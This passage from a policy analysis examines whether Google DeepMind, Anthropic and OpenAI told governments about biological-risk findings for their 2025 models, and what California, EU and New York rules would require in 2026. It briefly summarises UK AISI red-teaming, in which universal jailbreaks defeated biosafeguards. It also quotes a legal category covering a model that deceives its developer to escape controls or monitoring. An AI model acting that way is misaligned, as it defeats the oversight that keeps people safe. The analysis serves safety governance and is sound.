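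Google DeepMind ran its internal capability tests without the protections it later added, so those protections did not make the model appear less dangerous. The tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt and technical setup. The company did not think these differences affected its conclusions.

### The protections and who approved them

Google DeepMind released Deep Think with training and filters to stop dangerous answers, and limited how much people could use it. Software also checked conversations afterward and flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, some of them CBRN specialists. The company could disable serious offenders' accounts. Its protections against theft of the model's weights already met the level its framework recommends for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

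The company justified the release with an internal safety case, an argument that the protections reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that a model that has reached a CCL for misuse can go on general release only after a corporate governance body has approved its safety case. The company used this procedure for Deep Think even though it had not established that the model had reached the CCL. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed the safety case before launch.

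CBRN specialists tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, and other teams tested its protections against jailbreaks, but Google DeepMind did not say who any of them worked for. Anthropic and OpenAI both credited CAISI and UK AISI with testing their biological safeguards that summer. Google DeepMind's model card does not mention any government testing of the model's safeguards or capabilities.

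### Whether any government had access

Seven external experts took part in the exercise that produced the alert, so some people outside Google must have known before the release that the company was worried about CBRN risk. Google does not state in the card whether any of them worked for a government. The "specialist independent groups" that did the separate outside testing could also have included a government institute. Google later referred to "UK AISI and other third-party testers", so it evidently counts the British institute as a third party.

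On 29 August 2025, four weeks after Deep Think's release, a Google spokesperson said that UK AISI and others carry out safety checks on its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Deep Think belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family, so the statement could cover it. But the spokesperson was answering criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not mention Deep Think, biology or the date of any test.

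Isaac and Larter (2025) made a broader claim on 11 December, writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Deep Think would be a natural candidate for such tests because it outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on reasoning, mathematics and coding, but the post again does not name it or report any biological results. The post is mainly about a new research agreement, under which the company will share models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports. The research topics listed are monitoring how models reason and studying their social, emotional and economic effects.

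None of these documents mentions CAISI, and the August 2024 announcement of agreements with CAISI's predecessor did not include Google DeepMind. The US government is therefore less likely to have had access to Deep Think than to Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, though the company could have arranged access privately. Neither institute is known to have published results for the model.

There is no public evidence that UK AISI tested Deep Think before 1 August, that it tested the model for biological risk, or that anyone told it about the alert. It may well have tested the model at some point, given its continuing relationship with Google. The developers of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 said that government institutes had tested those models' capabilities before release, but Google has not said this about Deep Think.

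### Whether Google's own clause called for notice

In February 2025, Google DeepMind promised that it would aim to share information about a dangerous model with governments if several conditions were met. According to the company, Deep Think failed to meet at least two of them.

| Condition in the clause | Deep Think on 1 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind assesses that the model has reached a CCL | Not met: it had not made a final assessment |
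| The risk is unmitigated | Not met: it believed its protections addressed the risks it had identified |
| The risk to overall public safety is material | Not stated |
| Sharing information would help the development of safe AI | Not stated |

The clause can arguably be read more broadly. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, and it put the model through the safety-case review meant for models that have reached it. If doubt was enough to trigger the strict release procedure, perhaps it should also have been enough to trigger disclosure. A similar argument is persuasive for Anthropic's promise to give notice.

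It is much weaker here. Even if Google DeepMind had treated the CCL as reached for every purpose, the clause would have applied only to an unmitigated risk, and the company had approved a safety case saying that its protections dealt with the risk. The clause depends on Google DeepMind's assessment, so it would not apply just because a critic thought the protections might be inadequate. Only the company's own council is known to have reviewed that assessment.

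The clause did not call for notice at any stage that Google DeepMind has described. The case for notice is strongest for the period before launch, when the experts had reported substantial uplift and the new protections may not yet have been in place, so the risk could have been literally unmitigated. But the public could not yet use the model, and the company had not concluded that the model had reached the CCL. Even if the clause had called for notice, the company had promised only to "aim" to share information.

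The clause does not cover the situation in which officials might most want to hear from a developer, when experts see signs of danger and the company does not yet know how serious they are. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, seven weeks after the Deep Think alert, kept essentially the same conditions. It provides for help from external experts "as needed" after an alert, and allows the company to consult governments about development and deployment "where appropriate". Neither passage requires the company to tell a government about the alert.

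### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The only public account of when Google gave a government access to a Gemini 2.5 model concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released that model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests, according to TIME. But by then Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics believed the company had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit.

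Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. The card was eight pages long according to TIME and six according to Nolan. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that included results from specific evaluations. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers still could not tell whether UK AISI had taken part. A longer technical report followed in late June.

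On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK issued an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind's chief executive of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Press reports counted 60 signatories, and the letter's web page now lists 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, among them the former defence secretary Lord Browne. The signatories were not writing for the British government, so their complaint is not evidence of what ministers or UK AISI knew.

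The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII of the commitments, under which companies agreed to disclose how governments and other outsiders take part in their safety process, "if at all". The signatories objected that Google had refused to tell journalists whether UK AISI had tested the model. They asked the company to:

- treat any publicly accessible model as deployed
- publish a timeline for releasing future safety reports
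- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the exact dates of their tests

These accounts contain two date errors, neither of which affects the main complaint. The letter dates the first model card to a month after the release, but it came out after about three weeks. TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and cited safety checks by UK AISI and others as part of its "development process". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after 25 March, though its reply could easily suggest that the institute had tested the model before its release. Google said it had also shared the model with outside experts, including the private firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

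Whether this broke the commitments depends partly on what counts as deployment. The signatories pointed out that Google had promised to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators taking part "as appropriate". Google still described the model as a preview and planned a final version, so if an experimental release is not a deployment, UK AISI might have tested the model before it was deployed. The signatories rejected that distinction, and they had a good case, because millions of people could already use the model for harmful purposes if its safeguards failed. But "as appropriate" left Google some discretion over whether to involve an outside evaluator. Its months of silence about UK AISI are harder to reconcile with paragraph VIII, under which it had agreed to give an explanation even if no government took part.

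PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby, with DeepMind headquartered in London, and that the group was also concerned about other companies. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. The dispute therefore does not show that Google was unusually secretive by industry standards.

The letter has limited bearing on Deep Think, because it came out after the Deep Think alert and does not mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold in cybersecurity but not in CBRN, so UK AISI did not miss a biological alert by getting late access to that model. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have revealed Deep Think's results either, because Deep Think scored higher on every biology benchmark Google DeepMind reported.

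UK AISI's regular testing of Google's best models does not establish that it saw Deep Think before 1 August, because four months earlier Google had released its leading model to the public before giving the institute access. That earlier release does not establish that Google did the same with Deep Think either, since it handled the two releases differently. Google published a detailed safety assessment of Deep Think on the day of release, so the parliamentarians' complaint about delay does not apply. Their complaint about unnamed testers applies to the Deep Think card as much as to the earlier ones.

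### The Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the company initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report did not describe the analysis, say when the company finished it, or mention whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

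Google DeepMind also did not specify which definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 it had applied to Deep Think. The old definition concerned help with dual-use protocols and a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The September framework had redefined the level as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A government notified of the August alert would have needed to know which definition applied before relaxing its concern.

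Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a test of cloning and about equally well on SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind explained that its new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and gives less weight to capability in isolation.

That explanation is reasonable, since knowledge tests are a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve. But the new standard also made an alert harder to compare with earlier ones, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change came from the standard and how much from the model. Some of it probably came from the model or from the scenarios the experts used, because Google DeepMind's red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers only minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time, whereas the experts who tested Deep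 Think had estimated substantial uplift in places. The company kept its CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

It also drew on early results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, which Panoplia Laboratories ran and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. The trial compared novices who used language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Such a trial gives more direct evidence than expert estimates of whether models help novices, but this one did not include Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro, and the report gives no figures from it.

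Outside testers examined a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. In chemistry and biology, they found that it could save time for people with technical training, but that it gave others minimal help and sometimes set them back. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. Google DeepMind called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether one organisation or several did the work in each field.

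The company was more open about its contact with governments in its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote there that, as part of the model's safety testing, the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
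|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN alert threshold | Not reached | Reached | Not reached, under a revised framework |
| Detailed safety results | 34 days after release | Day of release | Month of release |
| Government testers in the card or safety report | None named in the April card | None named | None named |
| What Google said elsewhere | UK AISI had access, five months after the fact | Nothing about this model by name | UK AISI had early access, in the launch post |
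| When access began, by Google's account | After release | Not stated | Before release, if "early" has its usual meaning |

Google improved on the Gemini 2.5 releases by naming UK AISI at launch, but this only partly met the parliamentarians' request. Google gave no dates, and "bodies like" leaves open whether CAISI or another government institute also had access. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu mentioned UK AISI's access separately from the evaluations by subject experts, and did not say whether the institute tested the model's biological capability, its safeguards or something else. UK AISI may have been one of the unnamed evaluators in the safety report, but neither document connects it to the CBRN results.

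## September 2025 onward: what governments and outside reviewers have put on record

Almost everything known about government testing of the four models comes from the companies that made them. CAISI and UK AISI have also published accounts of their own work, and two outside indices have graded how much the companies disclose. Both institutes confirm that they worked with the companies, and UK AISI reports its biology findings. Neither account names any of the four models or mentions a developer telling the institute that a model had reached a risk threshold.

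### CAISI's statement of September 2025

NIST published CAISI's three-paragraph account, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), on 25 September 2025, 13 days after Anthropic and OpenAI posted theirs. CAISI wrote that it had worked with both companies to "identify security issues with their advanced AI systems" and to improve how AI security is measured. It said its research and evaluations had led to concrete security improvements, and it referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

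In this statement, CAISI officially confirmed that the work took place and that the companies made changes as a result, but it gave no dates for the tests. It described its staff as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, and its task as protecting the private sector from security risks such as malicious cyber actors. It did not mention biology, although OpenAI says CAISI tested GPT-5 for biological risk.

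CAISI referred readers to the two posts without correcting them, which lends some support to the companies' accounts of its work. That includes Anthropic's claim that CAISI attacked the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4, which at launch blocked only material related to biological weapons. The referral probably does not mean that CAISI approved every sentence. For instance, CAISI wrote that the evaluations "were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", whereas OpenAI described the two institutes' work on its products separately. Even full approval would not establish that either company gave formal notice, because neither claimed in its post to have done so.

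CAISI did not mention Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described these as new agreements that built on the earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind therefore probably had no equivalent agreement with CAISI when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think nine months earlier.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

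The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, dated 18 December 2025, calls the report the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing.

The report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025, a period that includes all four releases. The companies say UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the report's data probably include at least one of them. But the institute combined its results to show trends and deliberately left models and companies unlabelled, so outsiders cannot use the report to look up how a particular model did.

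In the joint reports of 2024, readers could compare the government's findings on a named model with the developer's. The Trends Report covers far more models and shows much more clearly how quickly they improved, but readers can't use it to check what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind concluded about a specific release.

The UK AI Security Institute also states in an appendix that companies let it use versions of their models through an API, in some cases before public release or with different safeguards from the public version. This confirms from the government's side that it sometimes gets early access. The institute does not say which models it received early, or how long before release.

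### What UK AISI found in biology

UK AISI mostly compared models with people who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | Best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | Experts scored 44% | Best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
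| Troubleshooting from laboratory images, three tasks | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% | Models first beat the experts in mid-2025 |
| Non-experts writing protocols for viral recovery | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Designing a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA | None reported | Models could find the sequences but struggled to complete the design |

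The protocol study is the closest to the companies' thresholds, because it measured how much a model helped people without expertise. Participants wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model as in the internet-only group. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the low end is a considerable advantage.

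UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks at least one essential component. It had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. That shows a feasible protocol can work, but someone without training may be unable to follow it.

The UK AI Security Institute has also begun to study that problem. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and does not say how novices without a model did. The link between use and success is weak evidence on its own, since the most determined participants may have used the model more and worked harder at the task.

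UK AISI's troubleshooting result is more worrying than the result of ProtocolQA, one of the main tests OpenAI published, which covers faulty laboratory protocols. No OpenAI model matched the median expert on ProtocolQA in the company's corrected results, whereas UK AISI reports that every frontier model it now tests beats experts at troubleshooting. The two tests differ. UK AISI's questions simulate common problems in experimental work, and language models grade the answers. OpenAI's own test of tacit knowledge also gave a higher result than ProtocolQA. But an official who had seen UK AISI's scores in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have been more concerned than one who had read only about ProtocolQA.

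Whether models were "better than experts" at reading laboratory images when Claude Opus 4 came out depends on the test. UK AISI says that on its image test, models' answers were far worse than a doctoral student's until mid-2025, when models beat the experts for the first time. On SecureBio's virology questions with images, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts by February. The timing of UK AISI's result fits the releases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, but other developers released strong models in the same months, and the institute does not say which models beat the experts.

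These findings make the companies' caution look reasonable. By the end of 2025, a government body with no product to sell had concluded from its own tests that models could give non-experts substantial help with some of the written parts of laboratory work. It had also found limits, such as models failing to design plasmids from start to finish. It did not conclude that any model could help a novice make a weapon, and it cautioned that results in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. But it thought it might be underestimating what models can do, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always build special tools for them.

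### The reference to company thresholds

The UK AI Security Institute mentions the companies' thresholds once in its discussion of biology and chemistry, when it says it continues to assess systems "relative to labs' own risk thresholds".

Besides measuring scores, UK AISI considers whether a model has reached the level at which its developer promised stronger protections. It may have its own view on whether Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 did so. If it formed that view before a release, part of the British government knew of the risk whether or not the company gave notice. However, the report contains no such judgement about any model, and the sentence describing this work gives no start date.

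The sentence also doesn't show that companies tell UK AISI their conclusions. Developers publish their thresholds, so the institute can check a model against them using only its own test results. UK AISI and a company could also disagree without either being wrong, because the companies' frameworks allow precautionary treatment. For example, UK AISI might judge a model to be below High capability while OpenAI treats it as High to be safe.

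### Testing of biological safeguards

UK AISI's account of safeguards supports the companies more directly. The institute says it has "partnered with the top AI companies" to test their protections, and that the clearest progress has been in preventing biological misuse. It attributes this progress to additional layers of protection at several companies, citing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI training method as examples. It mentions no Google technique in that passage.

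UK AISI illustrates the progress by comparing two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer forbidden biological questions. For the earlier system, an expert found and applied an already public attack in ten minutes. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

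The later system may be one of the four models, since three of them came with the kinds of protection that UK AISI credits with the improvement, but UK AISI calls the systems only A and B. The comparison also covers only two selected systems, and UK AISI points out that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on others released very recently.

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) own report is consistent with OpenAI's September statement that the institute considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger. But the institute also reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Governments therefore knew that people with enough skill and time could defeat the protections on which the companies had based their releases. This makes it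 more important for officials to know a model's underlying biological capability, but UK AISI has published nothing about that capability that can be tied to a release.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside reviewers have also tried to measure how open the companies are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covers eight companies and has 35 indicators in six domains. The Information Sharing domain is the most relevant to whether companies informed governments.

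| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing (10 indicators) | A− | B | C |
| Risk Assessment (6 indicators) | B | B | C+ |
| Governance and Accountability (4 indicators) | B− | C+ | C− |
| Overall | C+ | C+ | C |

The order in the first row matches how much detail each company gave about government involvement in its releases. But each grade combines ten indicators, so a company could earn a high grade by publishing a great deal without ever telling a government that a model had reached a threshold. A company that notified governments privately would get little credit if the reviewers never learned of it.

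The reviewers also relied largely on what companies chose to reveal. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the December edition for the Future of Life Institute and reported that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had taken part in its survey for the first time. Survey replies can add facts that appear nowhere else, but they still come from the companies being graded.

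The July 2026 edition of the index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers based their grades mainly on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, supplemented by the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply to the survey. If the edition covered the same eight companies as before plus Mistral, all three developers considered here did reply. The grades are useful for comparing company practice, but they should not count as a second, independent source on whether a government received notice.

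### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The scores in the other index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), are easier to check because the researchers publish the evidence and reasoning for each point. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 specific things. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than ten.

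Indicator 82 covers whether a developer coordinates evaluation with government bodies after a model's release. To earn the point, a company must say which bodies it works with and on what types of evaluation. However, the researchers' example of a good answer includes a company stating that it does not coordinate with any government, so the indicator measures disclosure rather than coordination. It also concerns the period after release, when anyone in government could already have read the system card.

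Anthropic and OpenAI both earned this point. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, cites a sentence in Anthropic's September 2025 post about government testers finding weaknesses before and after deployment. The score does not independently confirm that statement, because the researchers were checking whether Anthropic had made a disclosure and could not test whether it was accurate.

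There is even less evidence for OpenAI's point. The company told the researchers that it had given CAISI and UK AISI "early checkpoints and launch-candidate versions" of o3 so they could evaluate its cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists no supporting document for this. The answer is also slightly odd because it describes giving them unreleased versions of the model for post-deployment evaluation.

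OpenAI rated o3 below High, but the statement is still relevant to what officials knew a few months later. ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 performed much like o3 on many biology tests, so an institute that had measured o3 would have had a good idea of what those models could do.

Two other indicators concern outside testing before release and contracts with risk evaluators. Anthropic earned the point for contracts by naming those who had evaluated its model's risks, including both institutes. It did not earn the point for testing because it had not disclosed the terms on which the testers worked, including who decides whether to publish the results. Readers therefore can't tell whether CAISI and UK AISI needed Anthropic's permission to publish what they found about Claude Opus 4, or were free to publish and chose not to.

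Google earned neither point because it would not name its testers. But its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* give more detail about them than its model cards do. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said that outside groups, some specialising in CBRN risks, had access before the model's general release and could turn its safety filters down or off. Google paid the groups for their time, and they wrote their reports independently of the company.

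Google wrote that the groups "included civil society, and commercial organizations", and did not mention a government body. This is consistent with its statement to TIME that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. If Google used the same programme for both models, the unnamed "specialist independent groups" in the Deep Think card are somewhat less likely to have included a government institute. The payments also make this less likely, since a public body would be an unusual recipient. UK AISI could still have had access outside the programme.

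The index is of limited use for the other releases. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Claude 4 includes Claude Opus 4, but o3 came before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google's answers are about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google submitted their own reports. Anthropic did not, so the researchers drafted one from public documents and used an AI agent to help look for anything they had missed.

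### Where the accounts agree, and why officials may have said little

| Claim | What the companies say | What the institutes say themselves |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems | Both companies say so and name models | CAISI confirms work on security, without naming models |
| UK AISI tested biological safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI say so and name models | UK AISI confirms such tests and mentions both companies' defences |
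| Institutes had access before release | Anthropic and OpenAI say so for specific models | UK AISI confirms early access "in some cases" |
| Institutes measured biological capability | OpenAI says so for GPT-5; Anthropic reports CBRN testing of Claude Opus 4 | UK AISI reports combined results for many models; CAISI's statement mentions none |
| A developer told an institute that a model had reached a threshold | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports this in its September post | Neither institute mentions it |

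The company and government accounts agree most closely on safeguards. They were published separately, and UK AISI had no obvious reason to flatter the companies and included findings that embarrass them. For capability testing of a named model, the only account is the company's. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 is plausible, since UK AISI evidently runs biological tests on many frontier models, but no government source confirms that it ran them on GPT-5 before 7 August 2025.

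Officials had some good reasons to say little in public. The UK AI Security Institute wrote when introducing the Trends Report that it had until then shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". It also withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. If ministers and other agencies were the intended audience, the lack of a public report on a model is weak evidence that they were not told.

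Sensitivity is a weaker explanation for why governments haven't said whether they were notified. Once Anthropic had announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, confirming the date the company told the government would not have helped anyone build a weapon. The joint reports of 2024 also show that a government could safely publish some biological results for a named model.

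Fear of losing access is a more likely reason. Both institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, and an official who disclosed a private conversation about an unreleased model might be left out of later ones. The administration had also told CAISI to help American developers, and publicising the biological risk of their products would have fitted poorly with that task. There may also have been nothing to disclose, if the companies never gave formal notice and the institutes learned what they knew from testing.

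A minister's written answer, congressional testimony or correspondence released under a freedom-of-information law would be better evidence than any of these publications, provided it named the model and gave the date of the notice. A refusal to release such correspondence would prove much less, because British and American law both allow agencies to withhold documents on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality, and either could apply to a company's private report on biological risk.

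## 2026: whether the same findings would now have to be reported

A company that released a model in December 2026 with the same biological results as one of the four 2025 models would have to report more than companies had to in 2025. California law would require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release. If it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would also have to send the European Commission's AI Office a fuller report, which would probably count as formal notice. But neither set of rules would require it to tell the US or British government that the model had reached a biological threshold, and Anthropic has dropped its own promise to tell the US government.

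### What sets off each duty

The rules apply when there is a release, a large training run, an internal risk assessment or an incident, but a company's conclusion that a model reached, or might have reached, a biological threshold does not trigger any of them by itself.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release | Yes, with redactions |
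| California SB 53: risk summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
| California SB 53: incident report | A "critical safety incident" | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No, but anonymised totals from 2027 |
| EU AI Act: notification | Training above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Two weeks | The company need not announce it |
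| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | AI Office | Generally by that date | No |
| New York RAISE Act: transparency report | As in California | The public | As in California | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act: incident report | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Filed with the office |

The New York duties begin on 1 January 2027. The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 would start only in 2028, so it would not affect a release in 2026.

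### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the revoked Executive Order 14110. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think more likely to qualify. The developers have not published how much computing power they used, so outsiders cannot be sure that all four 2025 models would qualify.

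The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all exceed that.

By the time such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed routes to such harm include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

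The developer has to summarise the results whatever they show, so it could not omit a biological assessment for being inconclusive. This matters for the 2025 cases because all four were precautionary decisions made without a clear finding.

The law largely lets developers decide how much detail to disclose. Before it passed, a California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers do not have to publish scores or name their evaluators, so Google DeepMind's statement that "specialist independent groups" tested Deep Think would probably still be enough. OpenAI could again report that CAISI and UK AISI had evaluated GPT-5 and leave out what they found.

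A developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If Anthropic withheld some of its CBRN thresholds today, as it did in May 2025, an investigator could later ask for them.

For the four releases, this part of the law would mostly have made compulsory what the companies did voluntarily. It would have mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to all its free users in March 2025 and documented only after 22 days. SB 53 requires the report at "deployment", which means making a model available to a third party for use. This excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can still send an unreleased model to a government institute without publishing anything. Google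 might argue that the exclusion also covers an "experimental" release, but the argument would be weak for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

### What California's government would receive

A developer publishes its transparency report on a website and does not have to send it to any official. The state receives two other kinds of document, but neither is well suited to reporting the 2025 findings.

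Under the law, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, calls these summaries "quarterly catastrophic risk reports", which makes them sound broader than they are. The biological risk that worried the companies came mainly from members of the public using a released model. A company would not have to send the state an assessment of that risk, although it might well include one.

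The duty could still give California some advance warning, because developers often use a model internally before releasing it. If a company assessed whether an employee could misuse a helpful-only version, for example, the result would belong in the next summary. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders would not learn what the state knew.

Incident reports would come too late to serve as notice of a model's capability. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

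- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

A high score on a virology test is none of these. A jailbreak that defeats every layer of protection, such as the one UK AISI found in GPT-5, qualifies only if harm follows. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

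The California Legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It wrote in the bill's findings that incident reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the definitions it enacted cover harm and deceptive behaviour, so developers do not have to report a dangerous capability as an incident if nobody has used it yet.

California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they do not have to. The provision that allows this does not mention the quarterly risk summaries. The federal government could therefore remain uninformed even when the state has received a report or summary.

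The law also protects some employees who report to the government themselves. A developer may not stop or punish employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The protection could cover such an employee who thought the company was hiding a serious biological result, but it might not cover one who knew only that the company had taken precautions.

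Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the reporting duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The companies' own accounts therefore have somewhat more weight than in 2025, when no California law dealt specifically with such statements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

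### The EU and New York

The EU's duties are the same ones that began to apply in August 2025, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It therefore no longer has to rely on a developer's cooperation if the developer sends nothing. A model first released in December 2026 would also have no transition period, which three of the four 2025 models had.

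The notification based on computing power would still give the Commission no information about biology, so the Model Report under the Code of Practice matters more. A company that could not rule out that its model had reached its biological risk threshold would find it hard to justify the remaining risk in that report without saying so. That disclosure would count as formal notice to the Commission, but not to the US or UK government. The code remains voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it.

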